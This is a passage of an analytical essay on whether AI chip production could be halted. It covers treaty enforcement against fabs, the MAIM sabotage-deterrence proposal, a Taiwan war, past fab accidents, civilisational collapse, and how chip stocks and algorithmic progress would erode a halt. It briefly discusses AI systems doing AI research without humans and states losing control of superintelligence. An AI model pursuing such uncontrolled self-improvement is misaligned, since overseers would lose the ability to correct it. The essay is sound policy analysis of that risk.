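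A fab could become a target under Article XII, though the article does not name fabs. The grounds for action include breaches of Article VI, which requires monitoring of chip plants, and Article XV lists advanced chip-making equipment among the assets that enable superintelligence. Action would also require evidence that the plant served a project to build superintelligence, so an uninspected factory for phone chips should be safe. The draft wants inspected fabs to stay open, so force would close only fabs that met these conditions. But if governments adopted the complete ban that Scher and colleagues hold in reserve, a similar clause could cover any fab that made AI chips.

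### Mutual sabotage between rivals

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang expect states to use force against AI projects even without a treaty. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), argues that a great power would try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. They think each power would threaten to sabotage the other's project before it succeeded, and they call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

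The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but under MAIM a state would strike before its rival finished building the AI, instead of threatening to retaliate after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme.

MAIM is meant above all to deter what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which many AI systems do AI research without human involvement and design their own successors. The threatened responses would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Neither research in which people use AI as an assistant nor chip production would trigger these responses.

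Hendrycks and colleagues reject a general moratorium. Hendrycks and Khoja explain that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations. They want MAIM to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement with inspections. They also believe powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for "months or years". Even if this optimistic view of sabotage is right, the interruption would probably be too short to count as a lasting halt.

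*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world of mutual sabotage as a possible default, and lists destroying chip supply chains among the extreme steps states might take. It argues that such a world would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and could sabotage it.

Critics doubt both conditions. Abecassis argues that a foreign government could not tell when a rival had crossed the line, since companies hand over research to AI gradually. He adds that a recursion might move too fast for anyone to respond. Jason Ross Arnold also raises the visibility problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give a recursion months to years, and that vague threats can work. They note that American generals have never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear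 response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone would notice a national blackout immediately, while a recursion would take place inside a company's computers.

The other main objection is that sabotage delays a project without ending it. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to Abecassis. In the war games he knows of, which he concedes are a small sample, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, that a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme,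 which is about what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well continue and hope to keep it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to prevent superintelligence, because a threatened state has to spend money on protection and may choose less risky methods. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a way to reduce danger, but it concedes that a determined state could continue. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if such protection made AI projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states would have only missiles left to threaten with, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and assurance in place of threats of preventive war.

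Governments must also believe that superintelligence is possible and would be decisive. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could pull so far ahead, since the United States and China seem to be only months apart. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists as its first necessary premise that China expects a superintelligent America to leave it almost powerless. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine whether the race makes war more likely. The newsletter Import AI summarises their answer as yes, if people believe in powerful AI.

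Abecassis suggests drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chip-making or at the concentration of chips in data centres. This would solve much of the visibility problem, since fabs are hard to hide. It would also mean that mutual sabotage could lead to a production halt. But China could hardly threaten TSMC's main fabs without threatening Taiwan, and the United States could not threaten SMIC without threatening mainland China. Production would stop worldwide only if each side also closed its own and its allies' fabs, and two governments willing to do that would in effect have an agreement.

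### What a war over Taiwan would do

A Chinese attack on Taiwan, even for reasons unrelated to AI, could remove more chip production than any campaign of sabotage. Branwen writes in *Slowing Moore's Law* that such a conflict would at least interrupt deliveries to the rest of the world. He adds that the industry grew up in decades without a major war in Japan, Taiwan or the United States, so its steady progress is poor evidence that it could survive one.

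A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the damage. Suppose the war removes a share s of the world's advanced chip output, and that producers elsewhere then expand their output by a fraction g each year. Output returns to its old level after

T = ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(1 + g)

years. TSMC makes roughly 90% of chips at 7 nanometres or finer, by PauseAI's older figure, and most of its fabs are in Taiwan. With s = 0.9, recovery takes 5.7 years if the remaining output grows by 50% a year, and 3.3 years if it doubles every year. If enough production has moved abroad to bring s down to 0.75, the figures are 3.4 and 2 years. The growth rates are guesses, and the first years would probably be slower, because a new fab takes several years to build and bring up to a good yield.

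These figures fit Branwen's expectation that companies would recover from regional attacks within years. They are much shorter than the decade or more that Scher and colleagues think a state might need after the world had dismantled both its chips and its supply chain. In a war confined to Taiwan, ASML could still make lithography machines in the Netherlands, and the South Korean companies could still make memory. If the fighting spread to South Korea and Japan, recovery would take longer.

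Branwen doubted that a chip manufacturer could survive the loss of one or two fabs. TSMC had sales of about $14 billion in 2010, and soon afterwards it was planning a fab costing more than $9 billion. Its sales have since grown faster than the price of a fab, so it could now replace one far more easily. But a war over Taiwan might destroy most of its fabs at once.

Even a war that shut down Taiwan's fabs would not halt production worldwide, because fabs elsewhere could carry on, though some of their chips might be delayed because Taiwanese companies now package them. With most of the supply gone, prices would be very high and governments would want their own sources of chips for their militaries, so almost everyone would have a reason to rebuild the lost capacity.

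Force could lead to a lasting halt in AI chip production only if powerful governments already feared AI. A ruined fab would give those governments an opportunity, because fewer people would defend an unbuilt replacement than a working plant. The governments would still have to close the surviving fabs and stop everyone else from building new ones.

### Would a state attack fabs to delay AI?

Branwen thought a state could destroy the fabs, but he predicted "with ~100% confidence" that nobody would ever make a conventional military attack on them to delay AI. He argued from the early Cold War, when the United States was the only nuclear power and expected the Soviet Union to need another five to ten years to build a bomb. Some Americans proposed a strike or an ultimatum, but the government accepted an arms race even though the danger was real and well understood. Branwen reasoned that if the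 United States would not attack then, no state would attack a fab over a much more speculative danger.

What a state stands to lose by attacking explains its decision better than the size of the danger does. This weakens the argument's assumption that states attack when their reasons are strong enough. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. In June 2025 it attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States did the same nine days later. Iraq, Syria and Iran did not threaten the world as the Soviet Union did, yet no state bombed Soviet nuclear sites.

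| Possible target | What other states did | Could it retaliate severely? | Did other states depend on its output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb programme, 1940s | No attack | Yes, against Western Europe | No |
| Iraqi reactor, 1981 | Israel bombed it | Hardly | No |
| Syrian reactor, 2007 | Israel bombed it | Hardly | No |
| North Korean bomb programme | Sanctions | Yes, against South Korea | No |
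| Iranian nuclear programme | Sanctions, sabotage and air strikes | To some extent | No |
| Chinese fabs | Export controls | Yes, with nuclear weapons | Somewhat |
| Taiwanese fabs | Protection and investment | Perhaps, with American help | Yes, heavily |
| A future illegal fab in a small state | Unknown | Probably not | Probably not |

A state that destroyed TSMC's fabs would cut off the supply of chips for its own phones, cars and weapons, whereas Israel did not depend on the Iraqi reactor it bombed. This dependence is a better reason than the one Branwen gives to accept his prediction for today's leading fabs. A country with little AI of its own would lose less, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that Russia, for instance, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

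The prediction seems most likely to be wrong for the last row, an illegal fab in a small country under a worldwide ban. Such a fab would resemble the Syrian reactor if large powers feared AI as much as they fear nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to shift that way, and remark that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. There is little sign of this shift so far. Abecassis himself asks why states do not already go beyond export controls and use threats or sabotage to stop AI progress.

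Iran attacked buildings where AI runs during the 2026 war, though with a different motive. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit Amazon's cloud computing sites. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* describes this as part of Iran's retaliation for American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader the day before. Amazon said that drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates directly and that another drone damaged a third in Bahrain by landing nearby (Fortune, 2026). The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of such size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

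Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that the Bahrain site was deliberately targeted because such centres support the enemy's military and intelligence work. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, notes that the American military uses Amazon's cloud, in part to run Anthropic's model Claude for intelligence tasks. It is unknown whether the strikes disrupted any of this use. Verdict's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* covers another reported strike, which came one day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies by name.

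None of this contradicts Branwen, who was writing about fabs and about attacks meant to delay AI. But a state at war will evidently attack computing that it thinks helps its enemy, whatever its view on superintelligence. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, expects such attacks to become more common as AI becomes more important. A state could attack a fab that makes chips for its enemy's weapons for the same reason. The effect on AI was limited in this case, since banks and delivery apps in the region lost service while Amazon helped customers move their work to data centres elsewhere.

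### Keeping fabs closed by force

A worldwide halt would have to close fabs in both the United States and China. Either government could close its own fabs by law, but it would have to attack a nuclear power to close the other's by force. Any third state would have to attack both. Force alone is therefore very unlikely to start a worldwide halt. If the United States and China agreed to close their fabs and could persuade Taiwan and South Korea to do the same, force, or just the threat of it, might stop the few countries that refused.

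Past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that a halt imposed by force would need continued enforcement. Iraq went on seeking a bomb in secret after Israel destroyed its reactor. Its programme ended only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit UN inspectors. When Iraq obstructed the inspectors in 1998, the United States and Britain bombed it again. Iran rebuilt after the Stuxnet cyberattack, accepted limits in the 2015 agreement, and was attacked again in 2025. Bombing delayed the programmes in both countries, and inspections and negotiated limits did much to restrain them between attacks.

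A ban on chips would need the same combination. If each attack set an illegal chip programme back by three years, a coalition would need four attacks to stop it for a decade, and would have to notice every attempt to rebuild. Article XII forbids permanent occupation and requires an attack to end once the threat has gone, so the coalition would have to decide each time whether to attack again. It would also have to keep chip-making machines out of the country, and its own members would have to keep their fabs closed while chips became scarcer and more valuable. By the fourth attack, its leaders might be new to office, and they would have to justify bombing a factory to prevent a danger that nobody would have seen if the ban had worked.

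## A halt through disaster or collapse

Fires, floods, earthquakes and power cuts have all stopped chip production in some places. Events like these may interrupt supply for a while but leave the industry intact. A long slump or a split in the world economy could leave the world unable to make the most advanced chips, while older fabs kept running. A nuclear war or an extreme pandemic might destroy industrial society, and chip-making with it. Only this last outcome would certainly be a lasting halt in production.

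### Interrupted supply

Branwen argues in *Slowing Moore's Law* that technical progress is fragile, and he relies mainly on three accidents. The first was an explosion on 4 July 1993 that destroyed a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, and killed one person. The plant made more than half of the world's supply of an epoxy resin used in chip housings, and the company had a one-month stockpile, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Explosion Destroys Tokyo Semiconductor-Material Factory* (1993). By the end of July, distributors were asking $65 to $72 for a memory module that had recently cost $33. The trade publication Tech Monitor called this a panic, because other resin makers were running well below capacity and chipmakers had resin in stock.

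In August, Tech Monitor reported that Sumitomo might need at least six months to restart. But one of its two production lines had little damage, and rivals in Japan and Taiwan increased their output, according to a later Tech Monitor report. Sumitomo was producing again by the beginning of December, less than five months after the explosion, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Semiconductor Group Says Shortage of Chip Resins Averted*.

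The fire explains why memory prices doubled in July 1993, but it hardly explains why they stayed high for years after the resin supply recovered. Branwen suggests that the fire had long-lasting effects, because memory prices, which normally fall fast, stayed level from about 1993 to 1997. But he also quotes an industry analyst, Jim Handy, who says that a shortage was already developing before the fire and that it lasted until the end of 1995 for other reasons. A memory chip cost $10.85 in early 1993, before the fire, and $12.73 two years later, an increase that the Los Angeles Times (1995) attributed to a stronger yen and more demanding software. A glut followed, and memory revenue fell by nearly 40% in 1996, according to *DRAM market down* (2002). The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry* describes how excess supply forced many manufacturers to adjust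 production.

Branwen's second case is smaller, and he overstates it. Early on 8 December 2010, the voltage at Toshiba's flash-memory plant in Yokkaichi dropped for 0.07 seconds, too sharply for the backup system to handle. Wafers take eight to twelve weeks to process, and a power failure often ruins those inside the machines. In a statement quoted by the risk analyst Robert Charette, Toshiba said the plant was close to normal two days later.

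According to Branwen, this cut Toshiba's production for the quarter by 20% and the world's by 7.5%. But in the Wall Street Journal article he cites, Toshiba warned only that its shipments could fall by *as much as* 20% over about two months, and one analyst thought the real loss might be much smaller. Michael Yang of the research firm iSuppli calculated that a 20% drop would equal 7.5% of world shipments for those two months, and he expected no effect on the year as a whole. A 7.5% loss over two months is 5% of a quarter's supply, which matches the maximum given a week later in TrendForce's *1H'Dec. mainstream MLC NAND Flash contract price rebounded 3-11%* (2010).

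The results show little sign of the predicted loss. Toshiba's revenue from flash memory rose by 13.9% in the first quarter of 2011, according to *NAND Flash Race Heats Up in 1Q11* (Yang, 2011). The industry shipped about 13% more flash memory than in the previous quarter, and average prices fell by about 3%, according to *1Q11 Sales Ranking of Branded NAND Flash Makers* (DRAMeXchange, 2011). The power dip might have slowed the growth in shipments, but it clearly didn't set the industry back.

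Two other accidents that Branwen mentions are better evidence of fragility. In June 2019, a 13-minute power cut at a fab shared by Toshiba and Western Digital eliminated an estimated 16% of the world's flash memory output for the quarter. In 2000, workers and sprinklers put out a fire at a Philips chip plant in New Mexico in under ten minutes. The fire directly ruined only eight trays of wafers, but smoke and soot contaminated much of the plant, and deliveries stopped for weeks or months. Nokia, a customer, reacted as soon as it understood the extent of the disruption. Its rival Ericsson expected a short delay, had no alternative supplier ready, and lost about half a billion dollars.

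His third main case, the Thai floods of October 2011, supports him best, although it concerns hard drives rather than chips. The floods reached an area with about a quarter of the world's hard drive manufacturing capacity. Western Digital restarted one plant in December, others stayed shut until March 2012, and world shipments did not return to their old volume until September 2012. Prices took longer to recover. The storage company Backblaze, whose figures Branwen quotes, paid 4 cents per gigabyte in September 2011 and up to 6 cents during the shortage, and did not pay 4 cents again until September 2013, two years after the price was first at that level.

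Branwen thinks the damage was even greater. He assumed that the cost of storage halves every 12 months, and started from August 2012, when three terabytes cost $150, or 20 gigabytes per dollar. At that rate a dollar should have bought 79 gigabytes two years later, but it bought only 33. However, Backblaze's costs had fallen by only 45% in the two years before January 2011, which means they halved about every 2.3 years. At that slower rate, 20 gigabytes per dollar becomes 36 after two years, close to Branwen's 33. The comparison is rough, because he tracked the cheapest drive on sale and Backblaze tracked its average costs. Still, it suggests that the floods set the industry back about two years and that prices then fell at roughly their old pace. The decline slowed again later, but by then the industry had merged into three manufacturers and many buyers had moved from desktop computers to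 tablets.

Chip production has recovered faster from several other disasters. The Japanese earthquake of March 2011 took out 20% to 25% of the world's capacity for raw wafers and hit two companies that made over 80% of another packaging resin, according to TrendForce. Later that year, Circuits Assembly reported that the industry had repaired the damage and that one of the two resin makers was back to normal. After a fire at SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi, China, in September 2013, memory prices on the open market rose 40%. Extra production by SK Hynix and Samsung had curbed the rise by late November, according to TrendForce's *Global DRAM Industry Analysis and Outlook-4Q13* (2013), and Digitimes expected the plant to be back at full capacity by early January at the latest. After an earthquake struck Taiwan in April 2024, the main memory makers were running fully again by 8 April and lost about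 1% of the quarter's output, as I-Connect007 reported in *DRAM Manufacturers Gradually Resume Production*.

So Branwen is right that a tiny fault can ruin weeks of output, and the hard drive example shows that an industry does not always make up lost time. But output recovered within about a year in all these cases, usually much sooner, and none of them came close to stopping production worldwide. Repairs were quick partly because the rest of the world was unharmed and had money to spend. Competitors also helped, which may not always be possible. Other companies could make Sumitomo's resin, but ASML has no rival in EUV lithography. If a fire destroyed its assembly halls, nobody could expand a fab that relied on its machines until ASML had rebuilt. But the machines already in fabs would keep working as long as spare parts lasted, so fabs would still produce AI chips.

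### Losing the leading edge

Even an undamaged fab can become uneconomic if the market shrinks, because its owner has to recover its cost from fewer chips. Suppose a $32 billion fab makes ten million AI chips in its working life. The building and its equipment then add $3,200 to the cost of each chip. If customers can afford only one million chips, that share rises to $32,000 per chip, about the full price of an H100 in 2025. The fab could use its spare capacity to make phone chips, but people in a poorer world would buy fewer phones too.

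Branwen cites a 2011 model by Rupp and Selberherr, which assumes that the cost of a fab cannot exceed a fixed share of the world's annual economic output. With a limit of 0.01%, progress in chips would have started to slow in 2015, and with 0.03%, around 2025. World output is now very roughly $120 trillion, so a $32 billion fab costs about 0.027% of it. If the limit were 0.03%, a fall in world output of a little over a tenth would put such a fab out of reach. But nobody knows what the limit is, and the industry has already gone far past 0.01%.

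Similar forecasts have failed. In 2012 the *Financial Times* reported that Len Jelinek, an analyst at iSuppli, expected new processes to be too expensive for volume production from 2014. He was right that equipment would cost more and that companies would drop out, but the remaining companies found enough customers to pay for it. In a shrinking economy, they might not find enough. TSMC now depends on high-performance computing for most of its sales, so a collapse in AI investment alone could leave it unable to justify building its next fab, though it would still have good reason to keep running its existing ones.

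A divided world economy would have a similar problem even if nobody got poorer. Two blocs that refused to trade would each need their own leading-edge fabs, with only about half the market to pay for them. They would also have to do much of the research twice. The industry spent around $30 billion on research and development in 2009, or 17% of its revenue, according to a figure Branwen quotes. Each bloc would have to replace the parts of the supply chain it used to import, such as ASML's machines, Zeiss's mirrors or Japanese photoresist. China has been trying to do this for years with large subsidies, and a smaller bloc might give up.

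Governments could pay for a fab that no company would build. The Manhattan Project cost $25 billion to $30 billion in 2012 dollars, so a large and determined state could afford a leading-edge fab. Keeping it at the leading edge would be harder. A 2003 report on chips and American national security, which Branwen cites, rejected the idea of a fab owned by the Department of Defense, arguing that if the best research moved to China along with manufacturing, such a fab would be useful for only a generation or two of chips.

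The US National Security Agency ran a small fab at Fort Meade, Maryland, for decades. Around 2000 it was starting about 1,000 wafers a month, with features of 500 to 1,000 nanometres, while Intel was making the Pentium 4 at 180 nanometres. The fab existed largely to make old components that commercial manufacturers no longer wanted to supply. Between 80% and 90% of its small chips worked, but only around 15% of its large ones did, which suggests that a similar fab would struggle to make AI chips, since they are among the largest chips made. The example also suggests that a state can keep making chips on a modest budget if it accepts being several generations behind.

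The older processes would still supply chips for cars, household appliances, power grids and most weapons, as well as for AI. GPT-4 was trained on A100s, which are 7-nanometre chips. SMIC can make 7-nanometre chips without EUV machines, and Groq's AI chips use a 14-nanometre process. A world that had lost everything finer than 7 nanometres could still train a model of GPT-4's size, if someone was willing to pay for the chips and the electricity. AI would advance more slowly and cost more, but AI chip production would continue.

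The industry could remain unable to make leading-edge chips for a long time. An economy that has lost half its output needs 35 years to regain it at 2% annual growth, or 18 years at 4%. Meanwhile, suppliers would have to keep making spare parts for the older machines, and if they failed too, the industry could fall back another generation.

### Losing industrial society

No fab would survive a catastrophe that returned humanity to hunting and gathering. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied global catastrophes, tried to estimate how long the survivors' descendants would take to regain present technology. She wrote her draft between October 2019 and April 2020 and posted it more than two years later, with a warning that it was incomplete, out of date and probably wrong in substantial ways. By then she thought technological stagnation somewhat more likely than she had when writing the draft, mainly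 because extreme global warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers and could last for hundreds of thousands of years. She did not revise her estimates, so they are more optimistic than her later view.

*Homo sapiens* took 200,000 to 300,000 years to reach technological society, and Rodriguez uses 250,000 years as a rough upper bound on how long it would take to reach it again. People had no agriculture for most of that time. But once the climate had settled after the last glacial period, about 11,700 years ago, people in several separate regions took up farming within a few thousand years. She therefore expects farming to return within years of a collapse if the climate allows.

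Industrialisation is the harder step to judge because it happened only once, in Britain, and then spread too fast for anyone else to do it independently. Rodriguez treats the wait for it as random, with the same chance in every year. The chance that a farming society has industrialised after t years is then

P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/m),

where m is the average wait. Her best guess for m is 10,000 years. For a pessimistic case she supposes that Britain was lucky, and that only one history in ten would have produced an industrial revolution so soon, which gives an average of about 90,000 years.

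She then asks how much faster a second attempt would go, and multiplies five guesses.

| What would differ the second time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover goods to use and copy, but fewer easily reached resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge in books and old machines | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
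| Aversion to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All five together | about 3 to 90 times |

Dividing 10,000 years by these speeds gives her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years for recovery, and dividing 90,000 years by them gives a pessimistic estimate of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

Most of the optimism comes from the row on institutions, which she calls very speculative. She reasons that customs such as property rights and the scientific method outlast buildings, since many modern institutions go back centuries. If these institutions did not survive, the remaining factors would multiply to between 0.5 and 9, so a second industrial revolution might take longer than the first, and the pessimistic guess would rise to about 165,000 years. The ranges are also for average waits. With a random wait of this kind, about one case in twenty takes more than three times the average, or more than 100,000 years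 at the slow end of her pessimistic range.

People could die out before they recovered. For the natural risk of extinction, from causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, Rodriguez uses an estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. They infer from the long survival of the genus *Homo* that the risk is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. If recovery takes T years on average, the chance that it comes before extinction is

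870,000 / (870,000 + T).

| Average time to recover | Chance of recovery, extinction risk 1 in 870,000 a year | Chance of recovery, extinction risk 1 in 14,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 99.99% | 99% |
| 3,700 years | 99.6% | 79% |
| 33,000 years | 96.3% | 30% |
| 250,000 years | 78% | 5% |

Rodriguez puts the odds between 97% and 99.99%. Her lower figure is slightly too high for 33,000 years and would fit an average of about 30,000. The choice of extinction rate matters far more. The rate of 1 in 14,000 is based only on the 200,000 years for which *Homo sapiens* is known to have existed, and the true risk is almost certainly lower. From the same evidence, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think it is likely to be under 1 in 87,000, which would still give a 73% chance of recovery after 33,000 years.

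A deeper problem with all these odds is that they assume the same chance of industrialising in every year, which guarantees that people will do it eventually if they live long enough. Anyone who fears that the survivors would never industrialise again is questioning that assumption. The odds also leave out extinction through human causes, such as a war fought with weapons left over from before the collapse.

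Rodriguez was more hopeful in an interview that Wiblin and Harris published as *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (2021). Her best guess was that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at most. She said a population that had lost 90% of its people could regain its size in about a century at the growth rate of the 1960s, or in about 240 years at the rate of farming societies. The second figure implies growth of about 1% a year, but farming populations before 1700 grew at perhaps a tenth of that rate over the long run. At that rate, regaining the lost population would take more than 2,000 years, although survivors with plenty of empty land might grow faster.

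Some readers of Rodriguez's draft found her too pessimistic about recovery, and others too optimistic. One commenter thought 200 years would be enough, with a century to reach the level of ancient Athens and another to rebuild industry from surviving books and machines, because inventing things took people far longer than building them. Another feared that costlier fuel and minerals would keep economic growth below population growth, so that every gain went into feeding more people and nobody could save enough to industrialise.

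Rodriguez partly answers the worry about fuel. A single surface mine in the United States, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice what Britain produced in 1850, and its coal can be reached without very advanced technology. Survivors could also use charcoal. She accepts that several collapses in a row might use up the resources a recovery needs. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill also expects that recovery is likely, but he advised Rodriguez on her project, so his agreement adds little independent support. He wants people to leave easily mined coal in the ground, partly so that survivors of a collapse could use it.

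Survivors might also refuse to rebuild the technology that had ruined them. Rodriguez finds this implausible because every group would have to keep refusing for centuries, while any group that gave in would gain an immediate advantage. Forcing the others to comply would itself require advanced weapons and surveillance. Her argument is about technology as a whole, and people would have to give up much less under a taboo on AI chips alone. That taboo would still have to last until somebody could make such chips, and then persist even if neighbours wanted computers for other purposes.

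Chip-making would come back late in any case. In the interview, Rodriguez observed that the knowledge people most need to survive tends to be the most widely shared, so plenty of people would still understand germs even if hardly any brain surgeons were left. By contrast, few people can run a leading-edge fab, each of them knows only part of the work, and much of what they know is tacit, learned by practice and impossible to write down fully. Nobody would have a use for these skills for generations, either. The first microchips appeared about two centuries after Britain began to industrialise, so even a society that had steam engines again within a hundred years could still be far from its first fab.

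## How long a halt could hold against old chips, better algorithms and hidden fabs

A halt that left society intact would also leave tens of millions of AI chips running and thousands of researchers looking for better ways to use them. The chips would wear out, but improved algorithms would let developers do more with each one that remained. How long a halt could hold back stronger AI depends mostly on which of these processes is faster, but also on whether anyone could make new chips in secret.

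If the world starts with a stock of S chips, half of them fail every h years, and algorithms improve by a factor of a each year, then the effective compute after t years is

E(t) = S · 2^(−t/h) · a^t.

Effective compute here means the compute developers would have needed to do the same work with the methods they had when the halt began.

### The chips that already exist

Nobody publishes a full count of the world's AI chips. The best estimates come from *AI Chip Sales*, a database in which the research institute Epoch AI combines company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, up from about 12 million in the middle of that year. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the total grew by a factor of 2.6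 between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, which implies about 31 million by mid-2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a lower figure, 17.1 million, probably for an earlier date. It is hardly an independent check, because it gives the same growth rate as Epoch AI, 3.3 times a year since 2022.

These figures are rough. For most types of chip, the top of the database's 90% range is about twice the bottom. The count leaves out smaller manufacturers and does not subtract chips that owners have scrapped. It also counts chips when they are sold, and a chip may take one or two quarters to start running in a data centre. With that delay, 19 to 25 million H100-equivalents were running in mid-2026. The number running would therefore keep growing for up to half a year after the last fab stopped, as owners installed chips they had already bought.

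It is harder to say how fast the stock would shrink after that. Epoch AI says only that AI hardware generally lasts several years, that the exact figures are controversial, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. In 2024, Meta reported that during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty processors interrupted the work 148 times and faults in high-bandwidth memory another 72 times. If each fault had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would fail in a year, and half in seven or eight years. Engineers can clear many faults with a restart, so the true rate of loss was probably lower, though it may rise as chips age. At the growth rate Li reports, more than three fifths of the world's stock is less than a year old.

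Owners often retire chips that still work because newer ones do more with the same electricity. A halt would remove that reason, so owners would probably run old chips until they broke and strip dead servers for parts. But if governments closed all fabs instead of banning only AI chips, the small chips that control power supplies and network switches would also run short, and good processors might sit idle because they lacked a cheap part.

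A half-life of five years is therefore a fairly pessimistic assumption about the chips, which makes a halt look more effective. The stock would shrink by about 13% a year (2^(−1/5) ≈ 0.87), and algorithms would have to improve by only 15% a year to make up for the loss. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, effective compute after five years would be 3^5 / 2, or about 120 times what it was at the start.

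| Improvement in algorithms each year | Effective compute after 5 years | Effective compute after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 1.3 times | 1.9 times | 3.4 times |
| 1.7 times | 7 times | 50 times |
| 3 times | 120 times | 15,000 times |
| 6 times | 3,900 times | 15 million times |

The rate of algorithmic progress matters far more than the life of the chips. Even if half the chips failed every two years, effective compute would still be 43 times higher after five years if algorithms improved threefold a year. The lower right corner of the table is not a forecast, because no one knows whether such rates of progress could continue for a decade.

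A halt would still slow AI a great deal. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock kept tripling each year while algorithms improved threefold, effective compute would grow ninefold a year. With a halt, the world would take about eleven and a half years to reach the level it would otherwise reach in five. This comparison overstates how much a halt would slow AI, because the tripling probably cannot last. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and Epoch AI thinks compute cannot keep growing at this pace for long unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

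The starting date also matters. With a five-year half-life, the stock would need about seven years to shrink from 31 million H100-equivalents to the 12 million of mid-2025. Starting a halt one year later would therefore add about seven years to the time wear needs to reduce the stock to a given size. The added time is longer for running AI models than for training them, because newer chips have more and faster memory. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that the stock's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times over the same year, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1. At that rate, wear would take eleven years to undo one year's production. However, the 4.6 is calculated, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 chips reached only about half of their calculated output.

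Developers could also do larger training runs on existing chips if fewer companies controlled them. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was used for other purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on social media. A developer that could no longer buy new chips could rent these. Anthropic has already agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

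Under a production halt that put no limit on training, the largest developers could train bigger models from the first day without renting more chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). One million H100s at 40% utilization perform about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP in a hundred days, seven times the roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP used in the largest training runs with public estimates.

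### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely, partly because they measure different things. In image recognition, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every nine months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Matthew Barnett cites their result in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* and notes that it is very uncertain. For language models, a common estimate is a factor of about three a year, and a higher one is about six. MIRI has given a range of 16 to 60 a year for reaching a level that somebody else has already reached.

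A developer that is catching up knows that the goal is possible and roughly which methods work. It may also be able to train its model on a stronger model's answers. It loses these advantages once it has caught up, so MIRI's range is a poor guide to how fast the best AI systems would improve during a halt. The range is more relevant to someone with few chips who wants to repeat what a large company did some years earlier.

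That is exactly the problem for a limit on training runs. The largest run that MIRI's draft agreement permits, 10^24 FLOP, is 500 times smaller than one of 5 × 10^26. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a each year, the small run will produce a model as good as today's large one after

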